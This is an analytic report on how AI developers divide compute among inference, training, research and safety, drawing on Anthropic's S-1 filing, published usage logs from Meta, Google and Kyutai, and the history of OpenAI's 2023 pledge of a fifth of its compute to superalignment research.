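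*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) says that Anthropic also reports revenue divided by this expense, which it calls "compute efficiency". The ratio was 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025, 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. Sacra cautions that the ratio is not a gross margin, because the expense covers more than answering customers' requests. For the same reason, the ratio does not show how Anthropic splits its compute.

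Comparing the compute expense with other lines in the accounts gives the nearest thing to a split. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion and research and development spending of $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs. That cannot be right, because it exceeds the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives for all compute in the same six months. The research line must also include other costs, presumably pay, company shares and data.

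Anthropic's filing gives total costs by function and a total for compute, but reports on the filing do not show how much of each function's cost was compute. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the compute bill, which would be the share if the entire cost of revenue was compute. The share was probably lower, because some of the cost of revenue was probably for other things, such as customer support and payment processing. This matches Downing's reading of the filing, that less than a third of compute went to customers.

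The other 73%, about $6.5 billion, may not all have gone to research. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, which puts total operating costs at about $17 billion. Subtracting cost of revenue and research leaves $4.9 billion for sales, administration and anything else. Some of this may be compute for people who use Claude without paying, a cost that OpenAI appears to book partly as marketing. If Anthropic booked $1 billion of compute this way, research and development would have taken 62% of its compute spending. That share would fall below half only if these other lines included more than about $2.1 billion of compute. Research and development therefore probably took most of Anthropic's compute, but any exact share is an estimate.

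The same method gives a figure for the first half of 2025, although it takes more steps. Parekh reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, when revenue was $376 million, so compute spending was $0.94 billion. Compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, up 300% from a year earlier, which implies about $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which puts it at about $1 billion in the earlier period.

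| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.2 | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Cost of revenue | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Cost of revenue as a share of compute | 44% | 27% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its cost of revenue little more than doubled, which produced the margin reported in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Its spending on compute outside cost of revenue grew about fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. These totals are consistent with two explanations. Serving each dollar of sales may have become much cheaper, leaving more compute for research, or Anthropic may have changed how it assigns shared compute to each line of the accounts.

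### The press-based estimate for 2025

Before the filing, the best figures for Anthropic came from The Information's reports on its internal projections. Epoch AI used them to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40. The $4.1 billion is the figure The Information reported for training models. The $2.7 billion is Anthropic's direct costs, calculated from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, and Epoch AI assumed that these costs were all inference compute. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

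According to the filing, Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2025 was $4.4 billion. Revenue for the last quarter was about $2 billion, and dividing that by the ratio of 0.69 gives about $3 billion of compute. The total for the year is therefore about $7.3 billion, close to the press-based estimate of $6.8 billion. Actual revenue was $4.6 billion, also close to the projection.

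The inference figure looks plausible too. If cost of revenue was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, an annual total of $2.7 billion leaves $1.7 billion for the second half, which is between that $1 billion and the $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026.

The missing $0.5 billion could have gone to research or inference. Research and development took 56% of compute in 2025 if the $4.1 billion for research is correct and the rest was inference, or 63% if the $2.7 billion for inference is correct and the rest was research. This range is fairly narrow for a figure pieced together from leaks before the year had ended, but it still depends on the reported training cost being accurate.

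### What the rules require

US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to report cost of revenue. No rule requires them to say how much of either amount went to compute. Coverage of Anthropic's filing reports no explanation for the lack of a finer breakdown.

Anthropic does have a commercial reason for caution. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a warning in the filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply Anthropic and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its computing needs. Publishing a detailed split would give every competitor the same information. Anthropic probably has the data. Forlini also describes software that assigns workloads to its suppliers' chips, and such a system would normally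 record those assignments.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, argue that existing rules should already have led Anthropic to disclose more about its suppliers. SEC rules require companies to file any contract on which their business substantially depends. When Strauss and O'Reilly wrote in early November, Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's filing does list future commitments by supplier, including about $161 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, but not what it has paid each cloud company so far. The contracts contain prices and quantities, so publishing them would help outsiders estimate how many chips Anthropic's spending buys, but would not necessarily show what Anthropic used the chips for.

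Strauss and O'Reilly also want new rules modelled on the SEC's rules for oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce and their average price and production cost, all under common definitions. AI developers would report how many tokens they process for customers, with the revenue and cost per token. The companies would first need to agree on what counts as a token. Developers would also report how much of their contracted capacity suppliers have delivered and how much is in use.

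These figures would help more in estimating the compute split than the contracts would. Multiplying the number of customers' tokens by the cost per token gives the cost of serving customers, and subtracting that from total compute leaves research, internal inference and idle chips. Figures for capacity in use would help separate out the idle chips, but agents that Anthropic's own researchers run would still be mixed in with training. Strauss and O'Reilly have investors in mind, and the internal uses matter less to them because they mostly need to know whether the capacity will earn a return.

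The rules also affect what the compute expense includes. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is increasingly leasing equipment, which Strauss and O'Reilly say accountants treat more like an investment. If these are finance leases, part of the cost will appear as interest, outside operating expenses. Anthropic's reported compute expense could then fall relative to its revenue even if it used the same number of chips in the same way.

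Prices can distort the expense in a similar way. About $5 billion, half of the third-quarter total, was for short-term compute, at prices well above those in Anthropic's long-term contracts. Part of the fall in the ratio from 2.08 to 1.72 therefore reflects what Anthropic paid for each chip rather than a shift towards research.

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out another problem with comparisons to OpenAI, which is that Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full while OpenAI counts only its share. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. If Anthropic had counted only 20% of the value of 40% of its sales, its third-quarter revenue would have been about a third lower and its ratio would have been 1.17. The comparison would still not be fair, because the two companies have also differed in whether they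 pay for the compute behind those sales.

In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the annual accounts to the end of 2025 are audited, but the results for 2026, including the $18.8 billion, are not. A standard notice on the cover says the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. An auditor would check whether the compute expense was complete and correctly recorded, which is different from checking whether a chip was used that month for training or for serving customers.

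### What SpaceX's filing revealed

Investors first learned the terms of one of Anthropic's largest compute contracts from the supplier, SpaceX, which now includes xAI. SpaceX published its share-listing document in May 2026, five months before Anthropic's became public. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus and Colossus II computing clusters. That is $15 billion a year and up to $45 billion in total, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

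If Anthropic paid SpaceX the full $1.25 billion in each month of the third quarter, 38% of its compute spending that quarter went to SpaceX. Forlini reports that by October Anthropic had signed a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

Disclosure rules make sellers more likely than buyers to reveal such information. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that companies must name any customer that provides more than 10% of their revenue. No equally specific threshold applies to payments to each supplier. A customer paying $15 billion a year is very large for SpaceX, but Amazon and Google each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so Anthropic could spend far more with either of them before the 10% rule applied.

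A supplier's filing is a useful check on a developer's because it comes from a company with its own auditors and legal liability. If SpaceX's reported income from Anthropic did not match Anthropic's reported payments, investors could ask both companies why. But the contract price covers access to the clusters regardless of what Anthropic runs on them, so it doesn't show how Anthropic splits its compute between training, inference and research.

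## Splits taken from internal usage records at Meta, Google and Kyutai

A developer's own usage records are better evidence of its compute split than contracts or accounts, because they show which jobs ran, for how long and on how many chips. Meta and Google each published a split based on internal measurements in 2022, in papers about AI's carbon emissions. Inference took the larger share in both. Kyutai, a small Paris laboratory that publishes its research openly, later gave its training logs to outside researchers, who published a much more detailed split for a single model in April 2026.

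### Meta and Google before ChatGPT

*Sustainable AI*, a 2022 paper by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, gave a rough split of the power capacity of Meta's AI systems, with 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Experimentation meant trying out new algorithms and model designs. Promising ideas moved on to training, where models learned from larger and more recent data, often with further tuning. Training also included retraining models already in use, which Meta did every hour for its search service and every week for translation. Inference covered the trillions of predictions a day that finished models made for Meta's users.

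Splitting compute between training, inference and research leaves out the work of storing and preparing data, which can be substantial. For one of Meta's recommendation models, that work took 31% of the energy, experimentation and training together took 29%, and inference took 40%.

Power capacity also differs from energy use, because a company needs enough inference machines for its busiest hours and some of them will be idle the rest of the time. This may be why inference has a smaller share in the paper's figures for individual models. Wu and colleagues examined six models that accounted for the vast majority of Meta's inference. Inference caused about half of the operating emissions of five models and 65% of the sixth's, all below its 70% share of power capacity. The period over which the paper counted inference emissions could also explain some of the difference.

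Google's figures are for energy use. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) used data from one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They counted all the electricity used by Google's graphics chips and by TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, along with their servers, networking and cooling. They then added an estimate for inference on ordinary processors. They used profiling data to find how much processor time went to inference software, and converted that time to energy with readings from power sensors in the servers. The total is probably a little high, since some of that software has other uses and the method may count some processors twice.

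In all three years, about three-fifths of the energy went to inference and two-fifths to training. The totals include research, development, testing and production, but the paper doesn't separate them, so it doesn't show how much went to experiments.

These fractions are rounded, but they are probably much closer to the truth than an outsider's estimate would be. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) describes a University of Massachusetts study whose estimate of the emissions from one of Google's automated searches for a better model design was 88 times too high. The outside researchers had assumed older chips and an average data centre, which alone made their figure about 5 times too high. They had also assumed that the search trained full-size models thousands of times, when it used much smaller test versions.

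### Why recommendation systems are a poor guide

Five of the six models in Meta's paper were recommendation systems, which choose and rank what people see on the company's services. The sixth was a language model for translation. Training these systems took many small jobs. Half of the experiments on Meta's research cluster took at most 1.5 chip-days, and 99% took at most 24 chip-days. Even among production training runs, 99% took at most about 125 chip-days.

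According to Patterson and colleagues, training OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 405 chip-years, more than a thousand times as much as 125 chip-days. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 44,000 chip-days on much faster chips, and Olmo 3 is small compared with the models that OpenAI or Anthropic sell. Generating text during reinforcement learning also didn't clearly fit any of Meta's three categories.

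The Google figures cover the whole company, and language models were a tiny part of its AI energy use at the time. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020. If AI took 10% to 15% of that, as Patterson and colleagues found for the sampled weeks, and training took two-fifths of the AI share, training used 0.6 to 0.9 terawatt-hours that year. The final training run of GLaM, a 2021 Google language model that outperformed GPT-3, used 456 megawatt-hours, less than a thousandth of that.

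On the same figures, all of Google's AI work in 2020 drew an average of roughly 180 to 260 megawatts, while OpenAI had about 1,900 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Research and development took 30% of AI power capacity at Meta (experimentation and training together) and at most about 40% of AI energy at Google, unless much of Google's inference was for research. The 2025 estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly higher, at half or more. The older figures reasonably describe two advertising companies around 2020, but I would not use them to estimate a language model developer's split today.

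### The training logs for Moshi

López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, studied Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time. Kyutai developed it over nine months. It has four parts:

- Helium, a text language model that supplies the main model's starting parameters
- Mimi, which converts sound into tokens and back
- the main model, which has 7 billion parameters and takes in and produces speech
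- a data generator, which turns written scripts into spoken conversations for training

Kyutai shared logs of 3,534 training runs, covering every part of the project except Helium, for which it gave only the total compute for development and for the final run. The researchers measured each run by multiplying its duration by the number of chips it used. All the runs used identical machines with H100 chips, so the researchers didn't have to convert between chip types. The whole project took 3.26 million chip-hours, or 372 chip-years.

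The researchers then used the logs to sort this compute by activity. The table shows how many of the 372 chip-years went to each activity.

| Activity | What it includes | Share of compute | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and tuning | Choosing the architecture and settings, including ideas that Kyutai later dropped | 71% | 264 |
| Ablations and safety analyses | Tests of design choices for the published paper, and checks before release | 11% | 41 |
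| Failed runs | Runs that performed too badly to help in choosing settings | about 10% | 37 |
| Debugging | Runs to find and fix faults | 3.9% | 15 |
| Final training | One final run for each part and stage | under 4% | under 15 |

Debugging and failed runs together took almost 14% of the project's compute, and the true figure is probably higher. Some of Helium's runs must have failed, but the researchers could not separate them without individual logs. Helium accounted for 14% of the project's compute, and its final run took 15.5% of that, which leaves about 12% of the project's compute for Helium's development. The shares in the table add up to the whole project only if they include this 12%, presumably under design and tuning.

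Deciding whether a run was a failure or a design experiment also takes some judgement. A run that worked properly but tested an idea Kyutai later abandoned counts as a design experiment.

Failures were common but usually used little compute. Of the 3,534 runs, 1,472 failed, and only four of those used more than one chip-year. Ablations were much rarer but used more compute per run, with 13 of the 80 using more than a chip-year. Kyutai ran most of the ablations after training the final model, and they took about three times as much compute as the final training.

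About 13% of the logged runs, mostly those longer than a chip-month, used 89% of the compute. A developer could therefore account for most of the compute in a project like this one by classifying only its largest few hundred runs. This makes detailed reporting look less burdensome than it would if developers had to classify thousands of runs.

According to the logs, training runs also included some inference. Excluding Helium, 90% of the compute went to adjusting parameters and 10% to running the partly trained models to check their progress, which included generating samples for people to judge.

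### What a small laboratory can show

Final training took a much smaller share of compute for Moshi than for other models with published records. López-Rauhut and colleagues give three reasons. First, Kyutai was a new laboratory with no earlier projects of its own to build on. Second, speech-to-speech models were unfamiliar, so Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at full scale. Language model developers, by contrast, can use years of published results to predict from small models how a large one will behave. Third, the logs included early experiments and debugging that other studies often leave out.

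The differences between Moshi's parts support the second reason. The final run took 15.5% of the compute for Helium, a fairly standard language model, but only 3.9% of the compute for the main model's pretraining and 0.9% of the compute for Mimi. Helium's share is close to the 18% for Olmo 3, and within the 10% to 23% that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Logs and financial accounts have very different weaknesses, so the agreement between them is decent evidence that final runs take a minority of research and development compute for language models generally.

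Other open projects have reported higher shares for the final run. For BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, it took 31%, but that figure covers only work on the cluster that hosted the final run. The Allen Institute's earlier account, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), covers OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters, and later papers report its findings differently. Morrison and colleagues put development at about half of total compute, while López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the environmental impact to the final runs. The two would agree if development used half as much compute as the final runs, which would make it a third of the total. Either way, the development share rose sharply by Olmo 3, which Morrison and colleagues attribute to extra training stages, each with its own experiments. In the stage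 that trains on curated data after pretraining, development took 97.5% of the chip-hours.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that developers should at least report how many times more compute development took than the final runs. This number is about 4.6 for Olmo 3 and 25 for Moshi. It would be easy to publish, but harder to interpret for a company that develops many models at once, because one experiment can inform several of them. A company-wide annual split avoids this problem because it does not require assigning experiments to particular models.

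The Moshi figures are weak evidence for the rest of a large developer's split. The study excludes inference after release and has no category for research agents or reinforcement learning attempts. The project was also tiny by the standards of the largest companies. It used 3.26 million chip-hours, which OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied in under two hours. López-Rauhut and colleagues warn against applying their percentages directly to other projects.

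### What Meta and Google disclose now

Meta and Google have become major language model developers since 2022, but their public statements about compute are now less specific than those papers. According to Epoch AI, Meta does not give hard numbers for how it divides compute between Meta Superintelligence Labs (its frontier AI division) and the recommendation systems behind its main business.

In early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. This is weak evidence about the compute split, because the core business includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business. The core business's share would include the 30% not spent on AI, leaving 21% for recommendation systems. Generative AI would get the other 49%, which is 70% of the spending on AI.

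Epoch AI estimates that the division had between 33% and 80% of Meta's working AI chips in 2025, a range it calls "pretty rough". The estimate relies partly on an offhand podcast remark that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's graphics chips. It puts the division's share at between 606,000 and 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

On a February 2026 earnings call, Google said it expected "just over half" of its machine learning compute to go to its cloud business that year, after a similar share in 2025. It did not say whether it was measuring chips, power or money.

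To estimate Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69% were installed and running, which gives 3.4 million. It then assigns half to the cloud business and half to internal uses. It attributes to DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, for business use of Gemini, and 57% of the internal half, for research and consumer products. This comes to 46% of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

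Most of that uncertainty comes from the two DeepMind shares. If Google confirmed that DeepMind had exactly 46% of the working fleet, the range would narrow to roughly 1.2 to 2.1 million, reflecting the remaining uncertainty about the number of chips. If Google instead published the size of its fleet but not DeepMind's share, the range would still be about 1.1 to 2.3 million.

Outside estimates of DeepMind's training share are hard to reconcile with Google's own statement. SemiAnalysis put it at roughly 40% of all Google's compute. Training falls outside the half that goes to cloud, so this would leave only about 10% for all other internal uses, including search, advertising, maps and Gemini's consumer products.

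Google's accounts are weak evidence of its research spending. Alphabet, its parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which it says mainly reflect shared AI research and development. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's $19.2 billion of research and development expense. But Alphabet's figure also includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google pays much less for its own chips than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. Epoch AI concludes only that DeepMind may have used roughly 1 million H100-equivalents for research and development.

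The range for DeepMind's total compute is too wide to rank the lab against its main rivals. It runs from below Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic (1.19 million H100-equivalents) to above the top of Epoch's range for OpenAI (2.19 million).

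## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The amount promised depends on which total the fifth is taken from, and by the end of 2025 the possible readings differed by a factor of more than 60. People familiar with the work of the team set up to use the compute say the team never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI later described the promise as covering safety work across the whole company.

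### Two wordings in one announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise in two ways. In the opening, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it says the 20% is for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. Superintelligence alignment means making sure that AI much smarter than humans does what people intend. OpenAI calls the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" on this problem but expects "many teams to contribute".

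The first version seems to promise the compute to the team, while the second would also cover other staff working on the same problem. Neither covers safety work in general. OpenAI describes the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and reducing misuse, bias and disinformation.

The research plan helps explain why OpenAI promised so much compute. OpenAI aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human, and then run it on a very large scale. The team would first use AI systems to help judge other systems' answers on tasks too difficult for people to evaluate. It would also automate the search for harmful behaviour and for signs of it inside models, and would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. The largest use of compute would come last, once the automated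 researcher existed, so saving most of the 20% for the later years would have fitted the plan. The announcement gives no schedule, however.

### A fifth of which fleet?

OpenAI's promise covered only the compute it had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of 103,000 H100-equivalents for the end of that year is a rough stand-in for that total. It could be too high, since some of those chips arrived after July, or too low, if OpenAI counted capacity it had ordered but not yet received.

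A fifth of OpenAI's 103,000 H100-equivalents is about 20,600. The fleet then grew about 17-fold in two years, so 20,600 would have been only 1.2% of it by the end of 2025.

Even with the starting fleet fixed, the promise was ambiguous. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The table compares the first two readings with a fifth of OpenAI's current fleet, which is how many people understood the promise.

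| Reading | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share of fleet, end of 2023 | Share of fleet, end of 2024 | Share of fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 fleet in each of four years | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet in each of four years | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 20% of the fleet OpenAI has at the time | 348,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On the first reading, the four-year promise totals about 82,000 chip-years. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied that in about 17 days, and the smaller amount in the second row in just over four days. A company growing this fast can wait until close to the deadline and still keep such a promise with a small share of its compute.

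The cost in dollars also looks small now. Renting 20,600 H100s at $2 an hour costs about $360 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending, which its president has put at $50 billion. That spending has been growing about threefold a year, You finds. At that rate, a fixed budget that started at 20% of the spending would fall to 2.2% after two years and 0.7% after three.

Later descriptions of the promise often left out the date at which the compute was to be counted. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five US senators asked about a commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" in a post on 1 August 2024, reproduced by LatestLY, without giving a date. Anyone who read only these versions would probably expect a fifth of OpenAI's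 current compute, which by the end of 2025 was 17 times the amount originally promised.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and about 25 people remained. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do.

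Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that the team's budget was always far below 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

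The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a member of OpenAI's board to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

The accounts are anonymous, and Kahn published no usage records to support them. But they agree on the main point, and Leike complained of a shortage under his own name. That is good evidence that the team did not get a fifth of the 2023 fleet while it existed. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the second wording let other teams use the compute. Even so, a plan to provide most of the compute later would not explain why OpenAI broke up the team it had called its main research bet.

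Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical work for future ones.

In their July 2024 letter, the senators asked more specifically whether OpenAI would honour the 20% commitment and, if so, what steps it was taking. If not, they wanted to know what percentage of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would keep the promise, NDTV reports. His letter still referred to compute that OpenAI "had secured", but described the period only as "multi-year" and said the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company. He did not say how much compute safety research had received so far, which was easier to leave out because the senators had asked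 for a percentage only if the answer was no.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, since the company did say it expected many teams to contribute. But those teams were supposed to be working on superintelligence. If any safety effort counts, OpenAI could include work it was already doing in 2023 and had described as separate, and might reach 20% with little new research.

OpenAI also had fewer people left to do the original research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. They included John Schulman, one of the company's founders.

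### Anthropic's 6% and the proposed minimums

The most useful comparison for OpenAI's promise is Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. The filing suggests that research and development took between 62% and 73% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so safety's share of the total was probably around 4%.

That share is much smaller than 20%, but it could easily amount to more compute. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Four percent of that is about 48,000, more than double what a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 fleet would have been. Anthropic's fleet was probably larger by July.

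A single week is a weak basis for an annual figure. If a large training run started that week, safety research's share of compute would fall even if safety researchers used the same number of chips as before. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, and it plans for outside evaluators, working inside the company, to monitor measurements like these.

Several proposals would set a minimum share for safety. The best known is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

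A budget also includes pay and data, so a third of the budget is not the same as a third of the compute. Suppose a developer spends half of its research budget on compute and gives 6% of that compute to safety. To bring safety's share of the whole budget to a third, the developer would have to spend about 61% of the other half on safety. In practice, it would probably have to move a lot of compute to safety as well as hire more safety researchers.

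If OpenAI promised a fifth of its current compute, the promise comes close to the proposed third of research compute. Research and development used an estimated 50% to 65% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a fifth of all its compute would be 31% to 40% of its research compute. If the promise meant a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, it amounted to only about 2% of research compute by the end of 2025.

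ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would tie the minimum to how capable models have become. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and developers would have to give 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205, with higher shares after that. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd puts safety at 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost, at the lower end. The comparison is loose, because most of a plant's safety spending presumably goes on equipment that protects that plant. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is monitoring and misuse filters, not research. ptd says that 25% is not enough and defends it as something companies might accept, which could set a precedent for stronger rules.

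Other plans focus more on limiting capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. In Dean and Larsen's example, a developer that slowed down would cut this research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and customers would get 51%. The other 29% would cover safety research, misuse filters and idle machines. Such a limit slows capability research directly, whereas a minimum for safety might not slow it at all, because a developer could take the compute from its customers instead.

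*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking compute from customers makes their service worse but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives but makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that it is better to take compute only from customers if they stand to gain enough from the finished technology, and otherwise to take some from capability research as well.

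In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers for safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. The model assumes that safety compute produces knowledge which reduces later risk, so the figures are not evidence that a real developer would get the same benefit. They are still a reason to object to a promise that lets a company wait until the fourth year.

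### What counts as safety research

Any minimum share of compute for safety research requires a definition of safety research, and a lot of compute is hard to classify. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI called this a current alignment technique in its 2023 announcement, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and easier to sell. If all of it counted as safety research, so would part of the ordinary training of most commercial chatbots.

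Evaluations are also hard to classify, because a test of whether a model can break into computer networks helps a developer decide whether to release it and can also show the training team what to improve. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A log sorted by type of job would list the smaller training jobs as training, even though OpenAI said it ran them for safety.

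Misuse filters, which check customers' requests and the model's answers, serve safety but aren't research. They use more compute when a company has more customers, even if its researchers learn nothing new. Dean and Larsen put them in a separate category.

The same goes for the monitoring system that Constantin describes, which OpenAI introduced for its riskiest work. It adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, a figure unrelated to the 2023 promise. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's other compute, it would take up 4.8% of the total including monitoring. That is about four times the share that a fifth of the 2023 fleet represented by the end of 2025, so counting monitoring as safety research would make the promise much easier to meet.

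Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also help developers fix a model's weaknesses. Many interpretability studies use little compute compared with training a large model, so how they are labelled hardly affects the split. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats activities that need little compute as negligible for this reason. The label would matter more if a developer used large numbers of AI agents to examine its models.

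The automated alignment researcher at the centre of OpenAI's plan is even harder to classify as safety research. An AI system that can do alignment research as well as a person can probably do many other kinds of AI research, so building it would also advance capabilities.

Dean and Larsen would resolve cases like these by counting any compute that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, most of the work on an automated alignment researcher would probably not count as safety. Westover and Sheffield would also rather put too much in the capabilities category than too little, because they want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to get around it. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but companies would then get no credit for moving compute to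 safety.

A strict definition of safety research will miss some useful work, but a loose one could make a minimum share almost meaningless. In Dean and Larsen's example of a developer that is not slowing down, 4% of compute goes to research with minimal effects on capabilities, 4% to misuse filters and 64% to capability research. Safety research gets 4% on the strict definition, or 8% if the filters count. If the developer also relabelled a fifth of its capability research as safety research because it made models more reliable, the share would rise to 20.8%, enough to meet a 20% target without any change in how it used its compute.

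To make relabelling harder, Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. Readers could then see what a company had put in that category, but an outside auditor would still have to check that the descriptions were accurate.

Work that improves both safety and capabilities is a problem for Gan's model too. Gan tested rules that keep the safety share constant and found that committing to a share before knowing how well safety research will work makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless that research also advances capabilities.

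### Counting publications

Outsiders can see what a company publishes but not how much compute it gives to safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time.

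The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, and OpenAI's 59 posts in ten years average only about six a year, so I would not rank the companies on this evidence.

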